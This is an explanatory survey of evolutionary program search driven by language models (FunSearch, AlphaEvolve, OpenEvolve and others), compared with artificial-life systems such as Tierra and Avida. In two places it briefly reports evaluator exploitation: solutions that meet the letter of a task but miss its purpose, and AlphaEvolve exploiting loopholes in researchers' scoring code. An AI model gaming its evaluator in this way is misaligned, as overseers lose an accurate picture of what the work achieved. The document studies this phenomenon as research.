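# Evolutionary Search over Code, Models and Agents in Current AI Systems

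## Variation, selection and what artificial life leads us to expect

In evolutionary search, a computer program makes altered copies of the solutions it already has, scores the copies, keeps some of them and repeats the process. The method is decades old, and its products include antennas that NASA flew in space, as Mouret and Clune (2015) note in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. AI researchers have recently combined it with language models, neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text and can write or rewrite text, including program code. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems, a language model rewrites programs and a scoring routine decides which ones to keep. The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same loop to agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a file editor, to inspect, change and test things over many steps. Other researchers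 merge trained models and score the results.

Researchers in artificial life, an older field, build programs that copy themselves and watch populations of them for thousands of generations. They often see populations lose variety, candidates find ways to score well without doing the task, and new kinds of candidate stop appearing. If the newer systems really evolve, they should show the same outcomes, but a language model differs enough from random mutation that this is not certain.

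### Variation, inheritance and selection

Evolution requires that copies differ from their originals (variation), that the differences pass to later copies (inheritance), and that some variants leave more copies than others (selection). None of this is specific to biology. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett for the point that evolution follows wherever these conditions hold.

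FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), evolves programs through variation, inheritance and selection. The system puts two earlier programs into a prompt, sorted by score, and a language model writes a third. This step provides both variation and inheritance, since the new program resembles the old ones only because the model has just read them. An evaluator then runs the program. The system discards programs that crash, exceed their limits or give invalid output, and adds the rest to an archive. Selection happens when it draws new parents from the archive, favoring high scores and short code.

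Model merging evolves a set of weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour. Inheritance is direct, because the offspring's weights are calculated from the parents' weights or taken from them in whole layers. Variation comes from the choice of parents and mixing proportions, and offspring are selected by benchmark score. A self-modifying agent evolves the code around its language model, which sets the model's instructions, its tools and the order in which it uses them. The agent edits a copy of itself, so the mechanism that produces variation also evolves.

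Biologists separate the genotype, the inherited description, from the phenotype, the resulting organism and what it does. For a program, the genotype is the source code and the phenotype is its behaviour when it runs. Many genotypes can share a phenotype. Mouret and Clune give the example of robots, where many different blueprints produce machines of the same height, weight and energy use. A population can therefore contain a thousand different programs that all solve the problem the same way, so any claim about diversity has to specify whether it refers to genotypes or phenotypes.

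### Tierra and Avida

Two artificial-life systems supply most of the comparison. Ray's *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) introduced Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory (the "soup") holds 60,000 machine instructions. Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Tierra gives each program a slice of processor time in turn and occasionally flips a bit at random, in resting memory and during copying. When the soup is about 80% full, a routine that Ray called the reaper begins deleting programs, with a bias towards old ones and ones that make errors. Tierra does not score programs, but those that copy themselves more quickly or survive longer leave more descendants.

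A full soup holds about 375 programs of the original size, and Ray's longest runs executed 2.86 billion instructions. The ancestor executed 813 instructions per copy, so these runs lasted roughly nine thousand generations, though this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because genome lengths changed along the way. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. The most common has 45 instructions and lacks a copying routine, so it runs a neighbour's.

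Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* describes their main addition, which is that organisms receive extra processor time for performing computations the researchers choose. Avida thus has something close to an evaluator. In experiments by Lenski and colleagues, 3,600 organisms lived on a lattice, and each newborn replaced a neighbour or its own parent. The ancestor had 50 instructions and averaged 0.225 mutations per copy. The researchers rewarded nine logic functions. Simple ones doubled an organism's speed, while the most highly rewarded, EQU, which marks every position where two 32-bit strings agree, multiplied it by 32. Each run lasted 15,873 generations at the ancestor's pace, and a population tested about 12 million genotypes on average.

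### The three outcomes

Diversity loss is a shrinking range of genotypes or phenotypes, within one population or across repeated runs. Selection causes it almost by definition. In Avida, for example, the fittest genotype "comes to dominate the population", according to *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism*. In another experiment, Ray switched off mutation, put self-copying programs of 20 different sizes into a soup that favoured small ones, and let it run for 30 million instructions. Only the eight smallest sizes survived. A population can also lose variety by luck, but eight survivors chosen at random would be the eight smallest only about once in 126,000 tries. When Ray repeated the experiment with one parasite added, 16 sizes survived, counting the parasite. The loss therefore depends on what else lives in the population as well as on the strength of selection, although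 Ray describes only one community with the parasite and one without.

Evaluator exploitation means raising the score without doing the task that the score was meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes solutions that satisfy the letter of a task but miss its purpose, continuing a 2020 collection of such stories from artificial life and evolutionary computation. Exploitation requires an evaluator and a purpose behind it. Avida has both, but Tierra has neither, so Tierra's parasites aren't cheating.

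A novelty plateau is a lasting fall in the rate at which new kinds of candidate appear, whether or not scores still rise. When Ray set Tierra to favour large programs, genomes usually grew to several hundred instructions and then stopped, though in one run they passed 23,000. Genome size is a crude measure of novelty, and it is hard to judge whether a fall is lasting. In runs that favoured no particular size, programs of 80-odd instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then took over within another one or two million. Someone who stopped observing after a billion could therefore have mistaken a temporary lull for a plateau.

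Later work approached the question through statistics on which components of a population persist. In *Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) sorted systems by whether adaptive activity is absent, bounded or unbounded. They found unbounded growth in the fossil record but none in Echo, John Holland's artificial-life model. They also ran a "shadow" of Echo with random selection, an early example of a neutral control, which shows what variation does alone. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley then built toy models that reached unbounded activity, but found them so unimpressive that he doubted the definition.

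### Islands and MAP-Elites

Designers of evolutionary search have long known about diversity loss and have two standard defences against it, both of which the language-model systems also use.

The first defence against diversity loss is to split the population into islands that evolve separately, each choosing parents only from its own members. Every so often the islands exchange their best members, in a step called migration. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system for evolving programs, credits the scheme to Whitley and Starkweather in 1990. Separation stops one early success from taking over the whole population at once. FunSearch uses a harsher form of exchange. At intervals it empties the worse half of its islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. This spreads good programs, but each reset also reduces diversity by ending every lineage on the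 emptied islands.

In Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites, candidates compete only with others that have similar features. The user chooses a score and a few features that describe a candidate, then divides each feature into ranges to form a grid of cells. The algorithm fills some cells with random candidates, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of its candidate, and measures the copy's score and features. It puts the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the current occupant, which it replaces.

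Suppose the candidates are programs that pack boxes into a lorry, the score is the percentage of space they fill, and the two features are code length and speed. Each of the four cells already holds a program. The algorithm picks program C and alters it to produce E, which is short and fast and fills 60% of the space.

| Cell | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Short and slow | A, 40 | A, 40 |
| Short and fast | B, 55 | E, 60 |
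| Long and slow | C, 70 | C, 70 |
| Long and fast | D, 30 | D, 30 |

E displaces only B. It also beats A and D, but they stay because they are in other cells. Keeping the best four of the five programs would have removed D instead of B.

The reason to keep a program as poor as D is that it may be a stepping stone, a candidate with a modest score but a much better descendant. Experiments in Avida provide direct evidence that stepping stones exist. Lenski and colleagues traced the ancestry of EQU in the 23 populations that evolved it, and in five of them the mutation just before EQU appeared was harmful. Reversing those mutations eliminated EQU in three of the five cases. In one of those three, the harmful mutation had cut the organism's fitness by more than half.

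MAP-Elites guarantees variety only along the features that somebody chose. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) evolves programs that fight for control of a simulated computer and sorts them by behaviour, using the number of processes a program starts and the amount of memory it covers. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves search-engine ranking code, gives every island its own grid and sorts by code length and edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into another), which are features of the genotype. A grid sorted by such features can be full of programs that all work the same way, so a full grid is weak evidence that a search has kept its diversity.

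### Why the comparison is not straightforward

Mutation in Tierra and Avida is blind, and most of Avida's mutations are harmful or have no effect. A language model's edits are directed. Kumar and colleagues give their model the existing program and ask for changes that could improve it, and the model draws on what it learned in training about similar programs. A good result may then owe little to selection, since the model might have written the same program on the first request. Unlike random bit flips, a model can also favour the same few approaches, which would narrow a population even without selection.

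Inheritance can be looser too. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), each island has an agent that keeps one conversation throughout the search and can read any archived program, including those from other islands. A new candidate can therefore inherit from the agent's record of earlier experiments as well as from existing programs, and the islands are only partly isolated.

People choose the evaluator in these systems. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a programmer supplies the instructions, a first program and the scoring code before the search begins. Avida's list of rewards is a fair precedent for this, but Tierra is a poor one, so we can learn only a limited amount about evaluator exploitation from Tierra.

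Many searches with language models are also much smaller than Avida's, producing tens to thousands of candidates in total. DeepEvolve, the system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), keeps at most 25 algorithms on five islands by default, compared with Avida's 3,600 organisms. FunSearch is an exception, with about a million samples, but one Avida population tested more than ten times as many. Small populations lose variety by chance faster than large ones. In a short run, a hundred candidates without improvement are weak evidence of what a longer search would find.

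### When an outcome counts as reproduced

Because of these differences, an artificial-life outcome should count as reproduced in a current system only if the pattern appears in the data, a control links it to selection or variation, and the experiment rules out artefacts of budget or scoring.

The choice of control depends on the suspected cause. If a population narrows just as much in a neutral control, where scores don't affect which candidates become parents, then selection isn't responsible, and the remaining possible causes are chance and the language model. Independent sampling, which means asking the model for many solutions without showing it earlier ones and keeping the best, shows how much the model achieves without evolution. Swapping one model for another, with everything else fixed, tests the variation operator.

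Budget artefacts are easy to miss, and the most common is a flattening score curve. If a search draws its proposals (the single candidates it generates and scores) independently from the same distribution, the chance that the nth one beats all before it is 1/n, ignoring ties. The expected number of record scores is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 5.2 after 100 proposals and 7.5 after 1,000, so the last 900 proposals bring a little over two improvements on average. Because a search with no evolution would also show "diminishing returns", a flattening curve can't establish a novelty plateau. Scoring can mislead in a similar way. A noisy evaluator ranks lucky candidates first, and one with a maximum score stops registering progress once a candidate reaches it.

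The Avida study by Lenski and colleagues tested whether complex functions depend on selection for simpler ones. The complex function EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions earned rewards. It evolved in none of 50 more populations, each started from a different random seed, in which only EQU was rewarded. A smaller search budget does not explain the difference, because the EQU-only populations tested more genotypes on average, 21.5 million against 12.2 million.

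## How language models evolve programs: FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and open versions

Lehman and colleagues built an early loop of this kind in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), in which a language model rewrote programs that generate two-dimensional virtual robots and a simulator scored each robot by how far it moved. Romera-Paredes and colleagues credit that work as the first to show that a language model coupled to a scoring program can keep improving on its own output. In 2023 they introduced FunSearch, which searched for programs that solve open problems in mathematics. They published its selection rule in enough detail to work through by hand, which Google has not done for AlphaEvolve.

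### One cycle of FunSearch

The best-known use of FunSearch is on the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Mathematicians want to find the largest possible cap set for each n, but they know its exact size only up to n = 6. For n = 8 there are 6,561 lists, which can be combined in too many ways to check them all.

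For cap sets, most of the user's program is a fixed skeleton. It starts with an empty collection and repeatedly adds the list with the highest priority, skipping any list that would break the rule. Only the function that assigns the priorities evolves, and at the start it gives every list the same number. Because the skeleton enforces the rule, any priority function that runs properly produces a valid cap set, though a poor one produces a smaller set.

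In each cycle, FunSearch picks one of ten islands at random and draws two programs from it. It labels the lower-scoring program version 0 and the better one version 1, and ends the prompt with the header of an empty priority function, version 2. Codey, a code model in Google's PaLM 2 family, fills in the missing body. FunSearch requests four completions per prompt. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two example functions worked better than one and that further examples added little.

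An evaluator then runs each new program in a sandbox, a closed environment. In the cap-set experiments, the sandbox stops any program that runs longer than 30 seconds or uses more than 2 GB of memory. A program that finishes gets a score on each test input and joins the island its parents came from. FunSearch keeps low-scoring programs in the archive, with little chance of becoming parents, until it wipes their whole island.

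### How FunSearch chooses parents

Within an island, FunSearch groups programs by signature, the list of scores that a program earns on the test inputs. Programs with different code but identical scores share a group, so a group roughly corresponds to a phenotype. The system samples a group, favouring high scores, and then a program from that group, favouring short code.

If group i has an overall score s_i, for example its mean over the test inputs, the probability of drawing it is

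P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

This formula, called a softmax, leaves every group some chance and gives better groups more. The temperature T sets how much more. When T is high the groups are nearly level, and when T is close to zero the leader takes almost every draw. FunSearch lowers T as the island fills up, then raises it again:

T = 0.1 × (1 − (n mod 30,000) / 30,000)

Here n is the number of programs the island has stored. T falls from 0.1 towards zero over 30,000 programs and then jumps back to 0.1. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report using these values for every problem.

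In this invented example, an island holds 30,000 programs in three groups, so T is exactly 0.1. The last two columns show what the chances would be if the island grew to 45,000 and then 57,000 programs with no new groups.

| Group | Programs | Scores on three tests | Mean | Chance at T = 0.1 | At T = 0.05 | At T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29,000 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.7 | 9% | 2% | almost 0 |
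| B | 998 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 24% | 12% | 0.005% |
| C | 2 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9 | 67% | 87% | 99.995% |

Group A has nearly all the programs but gets only 9% of the draws. If FunSearch applied the same formula to individual programs, A would get 91% of the draws and C about 0.05%. Grouping therefore stops a behaviour from dominating just because many programs share it. It also keeps programs from A available as parents, and A is the best group on the first test despite being the worst overall.

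Suppose the draw falls on C, whose two programs are 200 and 400 characters long. Romera-Paredes and colleagues intend the shorter one to be chosen more often, but their printed formula mistakenly divides by the negative length of the shortest program, which flips the sign and would favour the longer one. Dividing by the length of the longest program instead gives the preference they describe, and the 200-character program then gets 62% of the draws. On that reading, the preference for shorter programs is mild, since no program can be more than about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as another in its group.

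Selection can favor high scores far more strongly than in the table, because T is not scaled to the units of a problem's score. When the score is the size of a set on a single test input, one extra element multiplies a group's weight by e^10, about 22,000, even at the highest temperature. On such problems, each prompt draws almost entirely on the one or two best groups. Little then preserves variety within an island, so the search relies mostly on having separate islands to maintain it.

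The islands don't stay independent for long either. FunSearch resets the weaker five every four hours, so after the first reset all ten descend from at most five. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that 2 million programs take about two days on a modest cluster, enough time for a dozen resets. At that rate an island receives at most 17,000 programs between resets, and its temperature falls only to about 0.04. A newly seeded island reaches the coldest, greediest stage only if it isn't replaced at the next reset.

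### What FunSearch found

For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs reached it. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 75% chance of producing no cap set of that size.

The search did better through an indirect route, in which it looked for admissible sets, objects that mathematicians use to assemble large cap sets from smaller ones. All 15 runs on three such problems improved the best lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with n. People contributed a good deal here. They read one of the evolved priority functions, noticed that it treated certain positions symmetrically, and restricted the search to symmetric sets. That raised the bound from 2.2184, where the unrestricted search had left it, to 2.2202. (The earlier record was 2.2180, and the proven ceiling is 2.756.)

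FunSearch was also reliable on bin packing, the task of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. It beat the two standard methods in all ten runs. On test sets of 10,000 items, its programs used an average of 0.44% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.90% for the better standard method.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by removing them one at a time on a hard admissible-set problem, with five runs per version. The full system found a complete set in two runs, and a version with one example program in the prompt found one in a single run. Versions with a single island, without a skeleton, or without evolution found none. Five runs are too few to make much of these counts, because two successes scattered at random over ten runs would both land in a given five 22% of the time. The full system's best sets were also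 the largest on average, which is better evidence.

They also replaced the language model with hand-designed random mutations. After more than 50 million programs, every one of those runs had stalled at least 240 elements short of a complete set of 3,003, while the successful language-model runs needed about two million programs. The random version still did better than they expected, which they attribute to the skeleton and the evolutionary loop. This is one of the few direct signs of how much of the result comes from the rest of the system rather than the model.

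In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a review for mathematicians and AI researchers, Davis (2024) called the excitement unwarranted and the contribution to mathematics not unusually great.

### AlphaEvolve's design

FunSearch could evolve a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and it had to be able to test each candidate within 20 minutes on one processor. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can evolve hundreds of lines of code in any programming language and spend around 100 hours of computing on testing one candidate. It needs thousands of model samples, where FunSearch needed millions.

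The programmer marks the blocks of a file that may change, and the rest of the code acts as the skeleton. The system picks a parent program and several others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. Users can add equations, papers or advice. The model usually answers with a list of replacements, each giving a passage to find and the new text for it, so one answer can change several distant parts of a program. If the code is short, the model can rewrite all of it. The system also evolves a second population of instructions for the model, which the model itself suggests.

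The faster Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many edits, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ideas. The best evidence on this mix comes from a later study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which ran 50 searches with a cheap model and 20 with an expensive one on a fairly easy problem. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but its price per token was a fifteenth to a thirtieth as high, so it was still the cheaper way to beat the published record, for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions. Georgiev and colleagues also report, without figures, that searches using only strong models did worse than searches that sometimes called a weak one. They suspect that the weak model adds variety.

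Evaluation happens in stages, starting with small or easy tests, and a new program goes on to the more demanding ones only if it does well enough. This saves a lot of computing, but a program with poor early results never gets a full score, even if it could have led to better ones. AlphaEvolve can also optimise several measures together. Novikov and colleagues report that this often improves the result even on the one measure the user cares about. They suggest that programs which excel on different measures differ in structure, so a prompt containing them leads the model to make more varied proposals.

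The AlphaEvolve white paper discloses very little about the archive. It spends one paragraph on it, and the only technical content is that the database uses an algorithm "inspired by" a combination of MAP-Elites and islands. The paragraph omits which features define the cells, how many islands there are, when they exchange members and how the system weighs scores when it picks a parent. Anyone can calculate the odds that a given program will reproduce in FunSearch, but nobody outside Google can do so for the version of AlphaEvolve that produced the 2025 results. Outsiders therefore can't judge how strongly it selects or what its archive does to preserve variety.

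### The ablations

Novikov and colleagues tested the parts of AlphaEvolve in the same way as FunSearch's, by removal. They used two tasks: finding fast ways to multiply matrices, and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. On matrix multiplication they compared the full system with five reduced versions:

- one that gave the model the same starting program every time, so that nothing evolved;
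- one without background material in the prompt;
- one without evolving instructions;
- one that could change only a single function;
- one that used only a small model.

They tried only the first two on the kissing number problem. They ran each setting three times, and the full system outperformed every reduced version on both tasks.

The white paper shows the results as curves, without a table of values. They support the claim that building on earlier programs helps, which later sections examine with larger samples. They don't isolate the effect of selection, because the version without evolution lacks both the archive and the choice of parents. Separating the two would have required a neutral control, which keeps the archive but chooses parents without regard to score. The tests also didn't include a version without the islands or one without MAP-Elites, so the white paper has no evidence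 that either affects AlphaEvolve's performance.

### Matrix multiplication and Google's infrastructure

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. To find a better method, AlphaEvolve evolved a standard numerical program that searches for such methods. One of the evolved programs found a method that takes 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that other methods already took fewer than 49, but those cannot be applied recursively to large matrices cut into blocks. The saving is theoretically interesting because, when the new method is applied recursively, the number of operations needed to multiply n × n matrices grows roughly as n^2.79, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's.

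AlphaEvolve improved the best known count of scalar multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. Its search program changed a great deal over 15 mutations, gaining a new optimiser, added noise and extra penalty terms. This is a fairly clear case of improvements accumulating along a lineage.

Google also uses an evolved program to help decide which machine in a data centre should run a new job. If c and m are the fractions of a machine's free processor capacity and free memory that the job would use, the machine's score is −(c + m + m/c + c/m), and the scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score. A machine scores −3 if the job would take half of each, but about −10 if it would take 90% of the processor capacity and 10% of the memory, because that would leave memory that no other job can use. Evolutionary search found this rule in a simulator, starting from the rule then in use. Engineers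 checked it on recent workloads that the search had not used, then installed it across all of Google's data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of computing capacity, which would otherwise stand idle.

Another evolved program chooses how to divide large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, Google's main family of language models. It sped up that operation by 23% on average and shortened training by 1%. In both cases the evolved code could affect only speed or efficiency, not correctness, because the scheduler considers only machines that can run the job and the way a matrix is divided doesn't change the product. AlphaEvolve also made a less consequential change to a chip design, removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Other design software found the same saving independently.

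### More than 50 mathematical problems

The broadest test in the white paper covers more than 50 open problems in mathematics where the goal is to find an object, such as a packing of shapes, that is better than the best one known. AlphaEvolve matched the best known object on about 75% of the problems, beat it on about 20%, and fell short on the rest. Many of the gains are small. For example, the record for the kissing number in 11 dimensions rose from 592 spheres to 593.

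A match with the best known object is hard to interpret. Novikov and colleagues think that many of the known objects are already the best possible, in which case no search could improve on them. All the searches began from simple or random objects, so the system still had to construct each match. But the language model may have seen a famous construction in its training data, and the match could then owe more to recall than to selection. The 20% of cases with improvements are more informative, because those answers can't have been recalled.

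Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, later extended the work to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short of it in some. They judged that it excels at problems that can be solved by combining standard ideas in ways nobody has had time to try, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They also found that it sometimes exploited loopholes in their scoring code.

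Their account describes a form of inheritance very different from FunSearch's. In the mode they used for most problems, a candidate is a program that gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. The search therefore passes on both the programs and the current best object. The same program can earn different scores at different times, because one that is good at rough early progress would do well at the start of a run and badly at the end, when only fine adjustments help. The final object often comes from a chain of specialised programs, none of which could have produced it alone, so running the last one from scratch would not reproduce the record.

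Human advice also changed the results considerably. One problem asked for the smallest possible Nikodym set, a type of point set, in a plane built on a finite number system with q elements. Without help, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only on the order of q log q of the plane's q² points. When the researchers told it that leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, without explaining how, it quickly found sets with omissions of that order, and eventually several constructions that matched the known one. With q = 10,000, q^1.5 is a million, about ten times q log q if the constants are alike. That one sentence in the prompt made more difference than anything the archive could do in the unaided run, so it is difficult to credit selection with results that depended on expert prompts.

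### AlphaEvolve as a product

*AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for cloud customers in December 2025, and Google made it generally available on 9 July 2026. Google runs the models, the archive and the software that builds the prompts. The customer provides a working program and writes the evaluator, which can run on the customer's own machines and send back only the scores. The service records the parents of every program (Google Cloud, *AlphaEvolve API reference*), so customers could in principle trace lineages as Lenski and colleagues did in Avida.

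Customers' searches are small. In the launch announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), the retailer Coolblue reports a demand forecast more than 5% better after 200 iterations, and the payments company Klarna reports twice the training throughput after nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. These are customers' own accounts, published by the vendor without repeated runs or a comparison with a simpler method given the same budget. They show that the product is useful to some firms but give little evidence about why.

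A laboratory at Old Dominion University used about 500 evaluations to evolve programs that model how mortality rises with age. It reports that programs with very different structures (diverse genotypes) all converged on the same known laws of ageing (similar phenotypes), and takes this as evidence that the laws are robust features of biology. Selection would also produce this convergence if the score rewarded agreement with those laws.

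Results depend heavily on the customer's evaluator. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner who thinks that language models get the attention, although almost all published results come from very well designed environments. The cap-set and Nikodym searches support his view, since experts wrote the skeletons, scoring code and hints.

### Open versions

Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, and others have built their own versions. Georgiev and colleagues mention OpenEvolve, DeepEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve filters out near-duplicate programs before scoring them.

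OpenEvolve is the closest to a reimplementation of AlphaEvolve. Its developers had to fill the gaps in the white paper with their own choices. They gave each island a MAP-Elites grid, which by default sorts programs by code length and by how much their text differs from that of other programs. Both features describe the genotype, as RankEvolve's do.

CodeEvolve also uses islands but relies more on the prompt. It shows the model other strong programs alongside the parent and asks it to combine their ideas. In some steps, it first has a model rewrite the instructions to push the search in a new direction.

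Both systems keep their search settings fixed during a run. FunSearch does too, except for its repeating temperature schedule. AdaEvolve adjusts its settings in response to progress. It measures how much each island has improved recently, explores more widely on islands that have stalled, and gives more of the budget to those still improving. When the whole search stalls, it asks a model for a new general tactic.

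EvoX evolves both the programs and the strategy that picks parents and decides how to vary them. A model rewrites the strategy, and the system judges each version by the progress the search makes while using it.

AdaEvolve and EvoX make the causes of diversity loss harder to trace. Anyone who knows FunSearch's formula can calculate how strongly it favours high scores at a given moment. In EvoX, the rule may change between proposal 100 and proposal 500. If the population narrows over that period, the cause could be the new rule, the language model or a shortage of good candidates. A researcher would have to rerun the search with the rule frozen to tell them apart.

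## What language-model mutation does to diversity

Selection makes a population of programs less diverse when most parents come from one successful lineage. A language model can also reduce diversity by writing the same few kinds of program whatever parent it receives. The archive may look much the same in either case, but the remedies differ. Separate islands stop one lineage from taking over, but they don't help if the model writes the same kinds of program on every island. Both causes are present in real searches, so the cleanest way to measure the model's effect is to run the search without selection.

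### Mutation chains without selection

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, did this with chains of 300 mutations. At each step they gave a language model one program, asked for a changed version, and used the result as the next parent, regardless of its quality. They rejected only invalid programs, which the model then had to correct. The prompt contained the rules of the programming language and the current program, but no scores and none of the chain's earlier programs.

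The programs steer an agent around a grid, in a tiny language with conditions, loops and sequences, four sensor tests, three directions and four actions, one of which is to do nothing. For every program, Gurkan and colleagues also recorded a skeleton, which keeps the control structure and replaces each test, direction, logical operator and action with a placeholder. Three invented programs show the idea:

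| Program | Skeleton |
|---|---|
| `IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)` | `IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)` |
| `IF(IS_HAZARD(LEFT), TURN_RIGHT, MOVE_FORWARD)` | `IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)` |
| `WHILE(NOT(IS_WALL(FORWARD)), MOVE_FORWARD)` | `WHILE(BOOL(PRED(DIR)), ACTION)` |

The top program turns the agent left at a wall and otherwise moves it forward. The middle program reacts to a hazard on the left but has the same structure. A model could write 180 valid programs with that structure by changing only the tests, directions and actions, so a count of distinct programs can greatly overstate how much a chain explores.

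The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Gurkan and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 paraphrases of the instruction "Produce a mutated program" and ran each paraphrase from three starting programs, for a total of 150 chains. The baseline was another 150 chains using subtree mutation, a standard operator from older work on evolving programs that replaces a randomly chosen part of a program with randomly generated code. They limited how deeply these programs could nest so that growth alone wouldn't inflate the count.

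| Chains of 300 mutations | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, small starting program | 37 | 7 |
| Language model, medium starting program | 40 | 5 |
| Language model, large starting program | 150 | 9 |
| Random subtree mutation | about 270 | about 143 |

The language-model rows are medians calculated from Gurkan and colleagues' full published results, and the last row is their own approximate figure. In 87% of the language-model chains, over 93% of mutations led back to a skeleton the chain had already visited. With most instructions, new programs became rare after the first 50 to 100 steps. A large program has more places to swap a test or a direction, so the model wrote four times as many distinct programs from the large start as from the small one, but hardly any more structures. The small language wasn't the constraint, since random mutation, the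 baseline, kept finding new structures in it.

The wording of the instruction greatly affected diversity. Gurkan and colleagues ran 30 chains from the medium program with each of four instructions. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" produced an average of 269 programs and 140 skeletons, about as many as random mutation. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" produced 52 programs but only 1.7 skeletons, so most of those chains spent all 300 steps on variants of a single structure.

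They describe the effect of wording as hard to predict. For example, five instructions that asked for small or slight changes each produced just four programs from the small start, while one that asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" produced 41. Their full results do contain a pattern, though. Only five of the 50 instructions led to 20 or more skeletons from all three starting programs, and all five asked for creative, exploratory or structural changes. Many of the others asked for slight changes, so some of the convergence is just the model following its instructions. But "Produce a program variant obtained via mutation" sets no limit on the size of the change, and it led to only 10, 4 and 9 skeletons from the three starting programs.

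Diversity also depended on the model. Gurkan and colleagues tested seven models with the same four instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and one skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached 301 programs, never repeating one, and 225 skeletons, more than random mutation. Both models that they tested with and without reasoning were more diverse with it. These comparisons use only one chain per model and instruction, and a single chain can be unrepresentative. In the main experiment, the one chain with the "exploratory modifications" instruction and the medium start visited 162 programs, while 30 later chains with the same settings averaged 269.

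Many chains ended in short cycles. The model changed program A into B and then back into A, and in one chain it did this for most of the 300 steps. Other chains stayed near one program for dozens of steps, jumped to a quite different one and got stuck again. Because the prompt holds no history, nothing discourages the model from undoing its last change. Gurkan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models that repeatedly paraphrased a text also ended up alternating between two versions.

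Models might explore Python more widely than the invented language used in this experiment, because they have read far more Python. Each new candidate also replaced its parent, whereas in a search with an archive, a repeated program wastes a proposal but removes nothing from the archive. Gurkan and colleagues never ran the programs, so their results concern only the genotype. Two programs with the same skeleton can behave very differently, and the Core War programs of Kumar and colleagues, which unlike these evolved under selection, converged in behaviour but not in code.

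### Search trajectories under selection

Van Stein, Kononova and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, traced the code that two search systems wrote under selection. One of them, LLaMEA, evolves complete optimisation algorithms from a single parent at a time. Van Stein and colleagues measured 26 features of each program, such as length and nesting depth, and plotted the programs on a two-dimensional map. Separate LLaMEA runs mostly occupied separate areas, while runs of independent sampling overlapped. Inheritance would produce this pattern, because each run stays near its own ancestors while independent samples all come from the same distribution. Each run may therefore be narrow even though several runs together cover a wide range of programs.

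This evidence comes from a plot of five runs per setting, made with a projection method that can exaggerate the gaps between groups. Gurkan and colleagues report that a follow-up from the same group, *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery* (2025), found that independent LLaMEA runs tend to cluster around structurally similar solutions. Both findings can hold if the runs differ in detail but are similar relative to the full range of possible programs. LLaMEA's programs also tended to grow longer over a run. More complex programs tended to score better on two of the three benchmarks in *Code Evolution Graphs* and worse on the third, so this growth isn't simply a sign of progress.

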